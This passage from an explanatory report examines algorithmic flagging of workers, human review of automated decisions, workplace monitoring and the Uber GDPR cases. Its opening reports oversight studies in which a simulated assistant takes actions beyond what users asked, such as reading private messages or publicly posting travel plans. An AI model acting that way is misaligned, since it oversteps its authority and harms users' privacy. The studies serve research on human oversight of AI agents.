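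Yan's (2026) experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* comes closer to prediction by exception. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

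One group decided on all 18 actions. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten. Those ten included all seven actions that went too far, so 70 per cent of the referrals were right, a far better record than the fraud software's. But sparing people the routine decisions did not make them stricter about the rest. The second group approved 46 per cent of the seven actions that went too far, compared with 40 per cent in the first group.

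A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions the assistant asked them about under those rules. Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task did not call for it. Without that action, the approval rates fall to about 32, 40 and 61 per cent for the first, second and third groups.

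People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the coding agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, though users supply corrections or missing technical context in only about a third of interruptions. In others, the agent was slow or had already helped enough.

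Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task and the time they had. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may be approving out of fatigue.

### Does human review excuse a bad system?

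Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that cover government use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green's main argument is that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it. An institution can get around the first by adding a person who approves everything. The second relies on people knowing when to overrule an algorithm, but American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants and so detain more people. The documents that take the third approach never define "meaningful", and Green thinks the measures they call for either do not improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

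He concludes that these policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. The promise of human oversight makes an agency comfortable with an algorithm it might otherwise reject, and lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to the person using the algorithm. A company could similarly defend software that is wrong about four in five of the people it flags by saying that an analyst reviews every case.

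One reply is that Green generalises from reviewers who work in poor conditions. He himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Experts doing their own jobs also show weaker automation bias, which counts against a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms.

Others accept the criticism and ask what good oversight would require. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that the debate has neglected when oversight is effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harms rarer and less severe, including any harms that the human intervention introduces. That definition is consistent with much of Green's criticism, because an analyst's presence alone does not satisfy it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025)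 adds that oversight is a job, and that employers and designers have paid too little attention to designing it.

Green does not want algorithms to decide alone either. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. A private employer has no equivalent of public approval, but it can test its reviewers before it relies on them.

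### Planted cases

The most direct test is to give reviewers cases whose answers the employer already knows. Many countries require airports to do this with software that adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that the weapon was fake.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In another round, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either together in the middle or scattered throughout. Both methods raised the share of real Ts that students found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. The students also searched a little longer before deciding there was no T, an average of 2.99 seconds compared with 2.76.

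Later experiments showed that planting targets helped only if they resembled the real ones. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, and feedback alone did not explain it. If a company planted cases of fake refunds made with discarded receipts, its analysts would probably get better at spotting that trick, but not a new one.

Planted cases would also let the company measure its analysts' accuracy, which it can't do from real cases when the analyst's verdict is the only answer on record. Some of the planted cases should be innocent, such as a busy week at the returns desk. If all of them were thefts, the company would learn only how many thefts the analysts miss, and the analysts might come to assume that most flags are right.

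Simpler remedies have a poor record. Becker and colleagues note that forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at did not reduce it. Requiring analysts to spend at least five minutes on each flag might therefore achieve little by itself.

### Judging before seeing the score

An employer can also ask analysts to reach their own view before they see the software's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an experiment with members of the public and people from West Point, the American military academy. Participants first made an identification themselves, then saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answer. Both groups switched to a wrong suggestion less than 10 per cent of the time. This does not show how many would have followed a wrong suggestion if they had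 seen it first.

In the bank experiment described earlier, loan decisions improved more when reviewers saw the score before making their own assessment, so a good score can be worth starting from. But an independent opinion is likely to be more valuable when four in five flags are wrong.

An analyst can't easily judge flagged cases independently of the machine, because he knows it flagged every case in his queue. The company would have to mix in unflagged cases and hide the scores until he had recorded a verdict.

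### More information and second reviewers

A clearer display does not necessarily improve people's decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how to display the work of an agent that uses a web browser. Their final design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

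The new design mostly rearranged information about what the agent had done. Even an excellent chart of the cashier's refunds would be limited in the same way, because it would not show the rota.

A second reviewer can help if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each of two analysts upholds 90 per cent of the flags on thieves and 10 per cent of those on innocent workers, and the company acts only when both agree. If their mistakes are independent, adding the second analyst cuts the number of innocent workers who face action from about 20 to 2, and the number of thieves caught from about 40 to 36. But if neither analyst can see the rota, both will probably uphold the cashier's flag. One experiment on the low-prevalence effect found that a second reader reduced it, but another found no reduction.

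If both analysts must agree to uphold a case, the second needs to check only the 60 or so that the first upheld, which takes 15 hours instead of another 61. The company should mix in some cases that the first analyst closed, so that the second can't guess the first's verdict.

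## What changes for the workers who are monitored

The analysts in the example company open cases on 244 workers and do not investigate the other 9,756. But the software found those 244 only by comparing everyone's records, so the company holds as much data on the workers it does not investigate as on those it does. Under older forms of supervision, a manager with no time to watch someone usually had no detailed record of that person either. Call centres are a good example of the difference, because supervisors there checked calls before software could do so.

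### From a few calls to all of them

Supervisors or quality staff traditionally listened to a small sample of each agent's calls and marked them against a list of questions. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) puts the sample at less than 5 per cent of calls. *The Algorithm Never Blinks*, a trade press article in CX Today, puts it at 1 to 3 per cent and reports that software can now analyse every call.

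Suppose an agent takes 1,000 calls a month and her supervisor listens to a 2 per cent sample, or 20 calls. If software instead scores every call and refers the worst ten to the supervisor, the supervisor listens to only ten, but all 1,000 count towards the agent's assessment, up from 20.

Scoring every call benefits the agent because it removes the luck of sampling, on which her marks used to depend heavily. If 5 per cent of her calls go badly, a random monthly sample of 20 will include none of the bad ones in about 36 per cent of months, and three or more in about 8 per cent. However, most of the 20 random calls were ordinary, so they gave the supervisor a fair impression of her work. A supervisor who hears only the ten worst calls may mistake a good agent for a poor one.

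The scores also contain errors. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at Observe.AI, which sells call-centre software, had 18 large language models answer yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real calls, such as whether the agent had acknowledged the customer's concern. When they changed a detail that should not matter, such as the agent's name, between 5.4 and 13.0 per cent of the answers flipped. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

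A flip can go in either direction, so these figures measure inconsistency and do not show that agents with certain names get worse marks overall. The rate rose to as much as 16.4 per cent when the models received information about the agent's past performance, which is the most worrying result for flagging. If an employer supplies old scores along with each new call, one bad month may affect how the software marks the next.

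### How many workers this affects

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. According to the OECD's summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of managers in the United States said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 per cent, and in Japan it was 40 per cent.

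These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes software that draws up a rota or collects data without processing them. In the four European countries, 67 per cent of firms had monitoring tools, but across all six countries only 14 per cent had tools for sanctioning poor performance, compared with 23 per cent that had tools for rewarding good performance. Among managers who used any of the tools, 27 per cent saw inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health as a problem.

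Workers report less monitoring than managers do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed people in every EU country in 2024 and 2025 (70,316 respondents, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*). Its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 37 per cent of workers had their hours monitored automatically and 36 per cent used cards that tracked when they came and went. Cameras monitored 14 per cent, and a similar share had their internet use monitored. One reason for the gap may be that a manager can truthfully report a tool that the firm uses in only one department. Another is that some workers do not know what their employer records.

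Monitoring is heavier in online platform work, where people find and do jobs through a website or app. In a survey described in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of these workers reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance.

Neither the OECD's summary nor the Joint Research Centre's has a separate category for software that flags individuals. The closest is probably the 9 per cent of EU workers whose employers both monitor their computer activity and use algorithms to evaluate them, but this group also includes people whom the software only ranks or rewards.

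### Staying inside the limit

Workers who know or suspect that a threshold exists can change what they do before the software flags them. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (2026), Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe interviewed 34 people in Britain and Greece who worked for BT or the outsourcing company Teleperformance, in 2022 and early 2023. The researchers found some of them through trade unions, so the group may be more critical of management than most call-centre workers. But interviews can reveal how people avoid being flagged, which the software's data may not show.

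One of BT's measures was adherence, which falls when a worker is off schedule. An adviser whom the researchers call Nick said that his adherence suffered if he took a 10 o'clock break at 10.01, or if a customer kept him on the line. Suppose the target is 96 per cent of an eight-hour shift, which allows about 19 minutes off schedule. If a call runs five minutes into his break and he still takes the full break, he is off schedule for five minutes at the start and five at the end. Two such calls put him below the target. He can protect his figure by shortening the break or hurrying the customer.

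Other interviewees described similarly rushed calls, which look good in the data unless the customer rings back. Paul, at Teleperformance in Greece, had to take the next call while still writing up notes from the last. Grace, at BT, said people rushed because they were conscious of how long a call was taking. She also remembered an older adviser who would listen to the customer first and start the work afterwards. He took too long on his cases, and managers eventually pushed him out.

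The same pressure can affect people's health. EU-OSHA describes laundry workers at Disney who started skipping bathroom breaks after the company installed an electronic board that tracked their performance in traffic-light colours. Colleagues could see the board, so embarrassment may have mattered as much as fear of a manager. The agency also warns that workers under pressure may remove a machine's safety guard to finish sooner.

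A threshold also makes unusual work riskier for whoever agrees to do it. The cashier now knows that a week at the returns desk can lead to a meeting with HR, so she has a reason to refuse the next time the shop needs somebody there. If she can't refuse, she may send a customer with a valid claim to a colleague once her rate approaches six refunds in a hundred. A picker who stops to help a trainee has a similar problem, because the time he loses counts against him, while the benefit appears only in the trainee's figures, if at all.

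Some workers fake activity instead. Paul described colleagues who put heavy objects on their keyboards, or who came back to move the mouse every five or six minutes. Small devices and programs can move the pointer automatically. As with Amazon's idle-time alerts, a gap in the record can have several causes. Someone reading a printed contract or talking to a client also leaves the mouse still, so an honest worker may fake activity to avoid having to explain a gap.

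When idle workers evade monitoring, the remaining flags become less reliable. Suppose software flags 150 office workers for inactivity, of whom 50 are idle and 100 are reading on paper. A third of the flags are right. If 40 of the idle workers then buy devices that move their mouse, and the readers do nothing, the software will flag 110 people, of whom only 10, or 9 per cent, will be idle. The employer might respond by looking for mouse movements that are too regular, and the device makers might then make the movements irregular. Each round requires the employer to record more about everyone, including the people reading on paper.

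### Monitoring, stress and performance

Research on monitoring gives little reason to think this software will make work easier, though employers often expect it to. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Omdia, cited by CX Today, leaders of North American contact centres gave reducing agents' mental load, stress and burnout as their top reason for investing in AI.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a meta-analysis of 70 samples from 63 studies, gives the most detailed figures. It reports each result as a correlation, r, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Monitored workers had slightly lower job satisfaction (r = −0.10) and slightly more stress (r = 0.11). Monitoring had no measurable relationship with performance (r = −0.01). Monitoring is supposed to prevent counterproductive behaviour, such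 as wasting time or mistreating colleagues, but this behaviour was slightly more common among monitored workers (r = 0.09).

These effects are small. An average correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in stress between people. But Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If those correlations follow a bell curve, monitored workers would be less stressed than others in about a quarter of settings, and much more stressed in some.

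The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in laboratories. Siegel and colleagues mention an experiment in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which can hardly reproduce the worry of losing a job. But laboratory experiments can show what causes what, while most of the workplace studies only compared monitored people with others. Stressful workplaces may be more likely to buy monitoring software, and an employer with a lot of misconduct has more reason to install it. Half the studies also date from 2009 or earlier, before software could score the content of every call.

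A second meta-analysis (Ravid, White and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*) found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. *The Invisible Eye?*, a study of workers who were already monitored electronically, provides some evidence for frequent checks, because shorter gaps between assessments were associated with better call quality. This finding is about how often to assess workers, so it does not contradict an average effect of zero for monitoring itself.

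The type of recording may matter as well. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the EU worker survey to compare ten forms of monitoring. Tracking people's bodies and movements, through cameras, wearable sensors or satellite location, was associated with less autonomy, more intense work and more unsocial hours. Monitoring computer activity was associated with modestly lower job quality or had no association with it. The results for physical tracking held whether or not the workplace also used algorithms to manage people, which suggests that recording may make jobs worse even without flags. But lorry drivers and warehouse staff, whom employers often track physically, tend to have demanding jobs anyway, and a survey cannot fully separate the effects of tracking from those of the job itself.

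### The evidence closest to flagging

All these results concern monitoring in general. To isolate the effect of flagging, researchers would have to record every team in the same way, turn on flags for a random half of them, and compare the two halves. Siegel and colleagues come closest. They compare studies in which workers had a performance target, which is much like a threshold, with studies in which workers had none. They also compare studies of systems that gave feedback with studies of systems that did not, and a flag can be a form of feedback.

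| Correlation of monitoring with | Feedback | No feedback | Target | No target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.31 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Stress | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The clearest difference is in stress, where the 95 per cent confidence intervals with feedback (0.21 to 0.33) and without it (−0.15 to 0.11) do not overlap. The result for targets is much less certain. Satisfaction was lower with a target, but the intervals overlap widely, and targets made little difference to stress. Neither feedback nor targets reliably improved performance.

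The studies with feedback may differ from the others in other ways, for example if more of them took place in real call centres. Feedback also includes praise and daily statistics, which workers see all the time, so 0.27 should not be read as the effect of a flag. Under prediction by exception, a worker may hear nothing for months and then learn that an analyst has a file on her. She might find the long silences a relief compared with daily scores, or find them worse if she knows that a threshold exists but not how close she is to it.

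### Alerts in the cab and alerts at head office

Workers have reason to want some alerts for the sake of safety. In a lorry with a camera facing the driver, for example, software estimates how long her eyes stay closed and where she is looking, and a motion sensor can detect hard braking or swerving. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the system registers an event and can sound an alarm in the cab, send a video clip to a manager, or both.

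The alarm in the cab matters most for preventing a crash. A lorry travelling at 90 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres in two seconds, so a driver who has closed her eyes for that long needs an immediate warning, which a manager watching the clip the next morning can't give. But a manager can do things the driver can't, such as change the rota. If most fatigue alarms come in the last two hours of the night shift, the shift is probably too long. The manager can discover this from totals for each shift and route, without drivers' names.

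An employer may struggle to tell from its own records whether the cameras prevent crashes. A fleet that averages ten crashes a year will have six or fewer in about one year in eight by chance alone, so a fall from ten to six after the cameras are installed proves little. Events are easier to count because they are far more common, but they can fall for bad reasons. A driver who brakes hard because a child has run into the road triggers the same event as one who was following too closely. If hard braking counts against her, she has a reason to brake more gently than she should. The camera may also record eyes narrowed against the sun as drowsiness.

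How much these false events matter depends on who receives them. Under the cost rule described earlier, if a needless alarm does the driver 1 unit of harm in annoyance and a missed case of drowsiness does 1,000, the alarm should sound when the chance of drowsiness is above 0.1 per cent. In practice the threshold has to be higher to avoid alert fatigue. If the alarm goes to a manager and leads to an investigation that does 400 units of harm to a driver who was not drowsy, the threshold should be about 29 per cent. A single threshold for both uses would either warn drivers too late or lead managers to investigate far too many of them.

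EU-OSHA gives the example of a system that detects when someone is working at a height without a harness, warns the worker and sends an alarm to a control centre. Alerting both is sensible when the worker is in immediate danger and might ignore the warning. The agency also points out that people may come to rely on warnings, even when only the worker receives them, and lose some of their own ability to recognise hazards.

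An alert that goes only to the worker can still put pressure on her. According to EU-OSHA, software at some offices of the British bank Barclays messaged workers when it classed their breaks as too long, and this made their work more intense. A worker who gets such a message knows that the bank has a record of her break, even if nobody else sees the message.

Prompts sent to workers can also be reported to their supervisors. The NZ Herald described a call centre in Rhode Island that used Cogito, a program that sends agents notifications during calls. After each call, the program totalled the notifications on a dashboard that the supervisor could see. It also notified the supervisor if an agent minimised the window, so agents who found the prompts distracting could not hide them without being flagged as exceptions.

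### Coaching or discipline

How managers use the alerts may matter more than who sees them first. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* compares employers who used software assessments of calls purely for coaching with others who used them in performance evaluations. Agents who received coaching could put the feedback in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense. In evaluations, much of the context was lost, and the scores became partly arbitrary. Doellgast and O'Brady (2020), in *Making call center jobs better*, found less stress in call centres that used monitoring to develop workers' skills than in those that used it to discipline them. Their evidence came from a survey, so good managers may account for both the coaching and the lower stress.

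A field study offers stronger evidence that coaching can work. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied a financial services company that used an AI tool's feedback on call-centre agents to guide their training. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet, and they concluded that the tool improved productivity. In such a system, an unusual result is a reason to offer the worker training.

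Whether the coach is a person or AI also matters. In a field experiment reported in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) separated two effects. AI can improve the quality of feedback, which may raise performance, but employees can react badly when they learn that the feedback comes from AI. This reaction was weaker among longer-serving employees, so Tong and colleagues suggest giving them AI feedback and having human managers coach newer ones. Hiding the AI from employees would be risky even if it were legal, given the evidence from Ravid and colleagues that workers have better attitudes to monitoring when it is open.

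The people Dencik and colleagues interviewed put much of the blame on managers. Rhys, at BT, said managers would change which statistics they monitored. Others contrasted lenient supervisors, who overlooked a late break, with micromanagers, who used the same figures against people. One interviewee knew someone senior in HR who admitted that managers could find grounds in the system for getting rid of a worker they wanted gone.

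Recording everything makes those grounds easy to find. Another BT worker, Shane, said advisers could have 14, 15 or 16 targets. Suppose a good adviser has 15 and misses each of them one week in twenty. If the misses are independent, she will miss at least one target in about 54 per cent of weeks. A manager who already wants her to leave will usually find an exception within a fortnight.

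## How a flagged worker can challenge the result

A call-centre adviser can at least argue with a manager who finds a missed target. Four Uber drivers, whose case reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023, learned by message that the company had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Uber told each of them that the decision was final, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Only one of the four messages described the alleged conduct.

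A flagged Uber driver has to find out what he is accused of before he can respond. His rights depend heavily on whether a person at the company made the decision, because European data protection law is stricter about decisions that software makes alone.

### From a flag to a closed account

Uber told the court that its fraud-detection software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules and alerted a risk team in Krakow when it found signs of fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment in the case, adds that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. Uber's protocols also required them to look at facts beyond the software's output.

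In principle, this is a better check than many companies have. But trip data rarely include the reason for a trip's route, so both employees could miss it. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report on a later case, Sterling writes that Uber's systems treated it as suspicious when drivers took unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips without intending to complete them. Location data can show that a driver took a longer route, but staff in Krakow would probably have to ask him to find out that police had closed a bridge or that the passenger wanted to stop at a pharmacy.

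### Who has to prove that a person decided

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal consequences for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let people give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

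Companies could easily avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions if any human involvement counted, so European regulators require more in their guidelines. According to slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law blog, human involvement may not be merely symbolic, and a decision is no longer solely automated if a person takes other factors into account. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola rulings, adds that this person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

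Drivers cannot see whether the staff in Krakow met that standard, and this hurt them in their first case. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of the risk team's work because the drivers had not contested it. Under Dutch civil procedure, courts treat uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). In Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, an Uber spokesperson said the court had confirmed that the company's processes had "meaningful human involvement", but the court had only accepted Uber's uncontested account.

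In a separate case the same year, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers on the ground that software alone had dismissed them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that Uber had one week to restore their accounts. This time Uber was the side that put forward no argument. It said it had not known about the case and called the default judgment "automatic and not considered", according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*. The two groups of drivers had similar complaints but got opposite results, and the court did not have to test in either case what Uber's staff did with a flag.

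In April 2023, the Court of Appeal looked for evidence of the human review. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that Uber failed to show that the risk team's investigations were much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. It also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side. It held that Uber had deactivated these three by solely automated means, in breach of Article 22.

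The remaining driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

Both sides later overstated the result. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported the drivers, wrote in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the court had found the human review to be "nothing more than a symbolic act". *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023) includes a statement from Uber that the court had confirmed that human teams carried out the review. According to WageIndicator, the court made the narrower finding that Uber had not shown that the review made a difference.

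Slides on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether the ruling partly reversed the burden of proof. In practice it did, at least on what the staff had done, and this seems fair because only Uber had the records. A driver can testify that nobody telephoned him, but he has no way of knowing what two Uber employees read before they closed his account.

An employer could meet this test with records it should keep anyway. If the analysts in the example company checked the rota for all 244 flagged workers and cleared 179 of them, the company would have good evidence that their review changes results. A company whose analysts uphold nearly every flag would find this harder to prove, even if nearly every flag is right.

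### What the company must explain

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the three successful drivers which factors had counted against them and how heavily each had counted, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. In a parallel ruling, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles to allocate work and fares. Both companies had two months to comply, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*.

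In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling that two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, had won six months earlier. According to the ADCU, the company had told them more about the human review but nothing useful about the profiling, and it had argued again that the decisions were not automated. The drivers still did not know why the software had flagged them. The judge thought Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model. By then Uber owed the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) gives the same figures.

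The driver whom Uber had interviewed was not entitled to an explanation of the software because, as Metikoš explains, the court read Article 15 as giving this right only for solely automated decisions. Metikoš argues that the wording also allows a broader reading, since it requires the information "at least in those cases", and that the Austrian regulator had adopted one in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a worker can lose the right to learn how the software assessed him because somebody spoke to him before the company dismissed him, even though the software may have influenced the outcome just as much.

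Even a full list of factors and weights can leave out how often the software's flags are wrong, which the worker needs to know. Suppose the clothing chain tells the cashier that her refund rate made up 70 per cent of her score and the time of day made up the rest. She would know to mention the returns desk, but not that four in five of the software's flags are wrong. That error rate might do more to persuade a manager or judge to treat her flag with caution.

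The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the outcome. The cashier's employer, for example, could tell her that she would not have been flagged for a rate of five refunds in a hundred.

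### Reasons for secrecy

Uber argued that details of its anti-fraud processes were trade secrets that drivers could use to evade detection and competitors could exploit. The worry about evasion is realistic, since a thief at the clothing chain who knows the threshold can stay just below it. Explanations given to individual workers can also help them infer the threshold. If Uber flags one driver for eight detours a week and doesn't flag another who made six, the two can compare their counts and work out roughly where the threshold is.

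To defend himself, a driver needs the facts of his own case much more than the threshold for being flagged. Uber could list the trips on which it suspects him of taking a detour. An honest driver could then explain, for example, that a bridge was closed. A dishonest driver would learn little from the list, because he already knows which detours he took.

The Court of Appeal likewise held that a complete refusal was neither proportionate nor necessary, since Uber and Ola could give partial information without revealing their secrets. For harder disputes, the Court of Justice ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a company claiming secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This procedure deals with the risk of evasion and makes it harder for companies to invoke secrets that do not exist, but it helps only workers who have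 already brought a complaint.

Secrecy can also hide the misuse of a system. Brahim Ben Ali, a driver from near Lille, told Swissinfo in *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that Uber had refused his requests for his data or met them only partly. After he helped organise protests in 2019, Uber disconnected him. He believed an algorithm had done it, but a manager who disliked the protests could have done the same. Because Uber gave no explanation, he could not tell whether to complain about automated decisions or about retaliation.

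### Suspension before anyone looks

Ben Ali took his suspicion to the CNIL. In 2020 a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a complaint there on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the case went to the Dutch data protection authority, which fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that no human was involved when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud. Drivers with low customer ratings could lose their accounts temporarily or permanently in the same way. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority, said, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income." The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990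 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. The company told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It said in Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) that it had dropped the policies years ago. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers whom Uber temporarily suspended for suspected fraud.

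The Dutch authority's decision concerns an earlier step than the Court of Appeal's 2023 ruling. The court examined what Uber's staff did before a deactivation became permanent, while the authority objected that the software had already shut drivers out before anyone reviewed their cases. If the authority's decision survives the appeal, a company that suspends people automatically will not be able to avoid Article 22 by having a human review the suspension later, and would need one of the three exceptions.

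A company might reply that a fraudster can keep stealing while his case waits for review. Whether that justifies a suspension depends on the precision of the flags. Suppose Uber suspended 100 flagged drivers for two days each, and only 18 had done anything wrong, the same proportion as in the example company. If each honest driver would have earned €300 in those two days and each dishonest one would have stolen €200, the honest drivers would lose €24,600 to save Uber €3,600. Uber could instead hold back the disputed fares until someone had checked them. Immediate suspension is much easier to defend when a passenger reports an assault.

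In this case, six years passed between the filing of the complaint in France and the fine. Drivers do not receive the money and have to claim compensation separately. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers get their data, told Sterling that it was preparing a class action. Another group has already brought one about pay and the allocation of rides, and describes it in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*.

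### When a flag counts as a decision

Many employers would say Article 22 does not apply to them because their software only flags people and a manager decides. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA said it had merely supplied a number. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might get no explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would say it had not made the decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

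In the cashier's case, the flag alone probably does not count, because nothing happens to her if the analyst closes the case. If the shop manager dismisses her because of the score, she could argue that the manager drew strongly on it. Effects less drastic than dismissal can also count. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* reports that in 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held Ola's deductions from drivers' pay to be automated decisions.

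The Court of Justice did not say what share of decisions must follow a score before the score itself counts as an automated decision. In the SCHUFA case, the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low. An employer that upholds 97 of every 100 flags is much like that bank. An employer that upholds only 40 is not, but its managers may have had no evidence except the score in those 40 cases, and the overall rate would not show this. SCHUFA and the bank were also separate companies. When an employer both runs the software and makes the decision, a court may simply ask whether the human review was genuine, as the judges in Amsterdam did.

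Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone who assesses this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act is more permissive than EU law in other ways. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that British companies can now make automated decisions on the basis of their legitimate interests, but must tell people about the decisions and let them contest the result before a human. The law firm doubts that these rules would have made Uber's process legal.

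Those safeguards apply only when no human was meaningfully involved, so an analyst who spends four minutes on the cashier's file may deprive her of them. The cashier needed a thorough check, but she now has a reason to prove that this one was worthless, while her employer has a reason to claim that it was thorough.

EU law creates the same incentive, and the European Commission has proposed loosening that law too. Its November 2025 proposal would let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

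California's governor signed a ban on AI-only firing decisions on 30 September 2026. The effect of such a ban depends partly on how much a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as AI-only. If a signature is enough, the ban will change little for workers whose managers already approve whatever the software flags.

### Rules that cover flags as well

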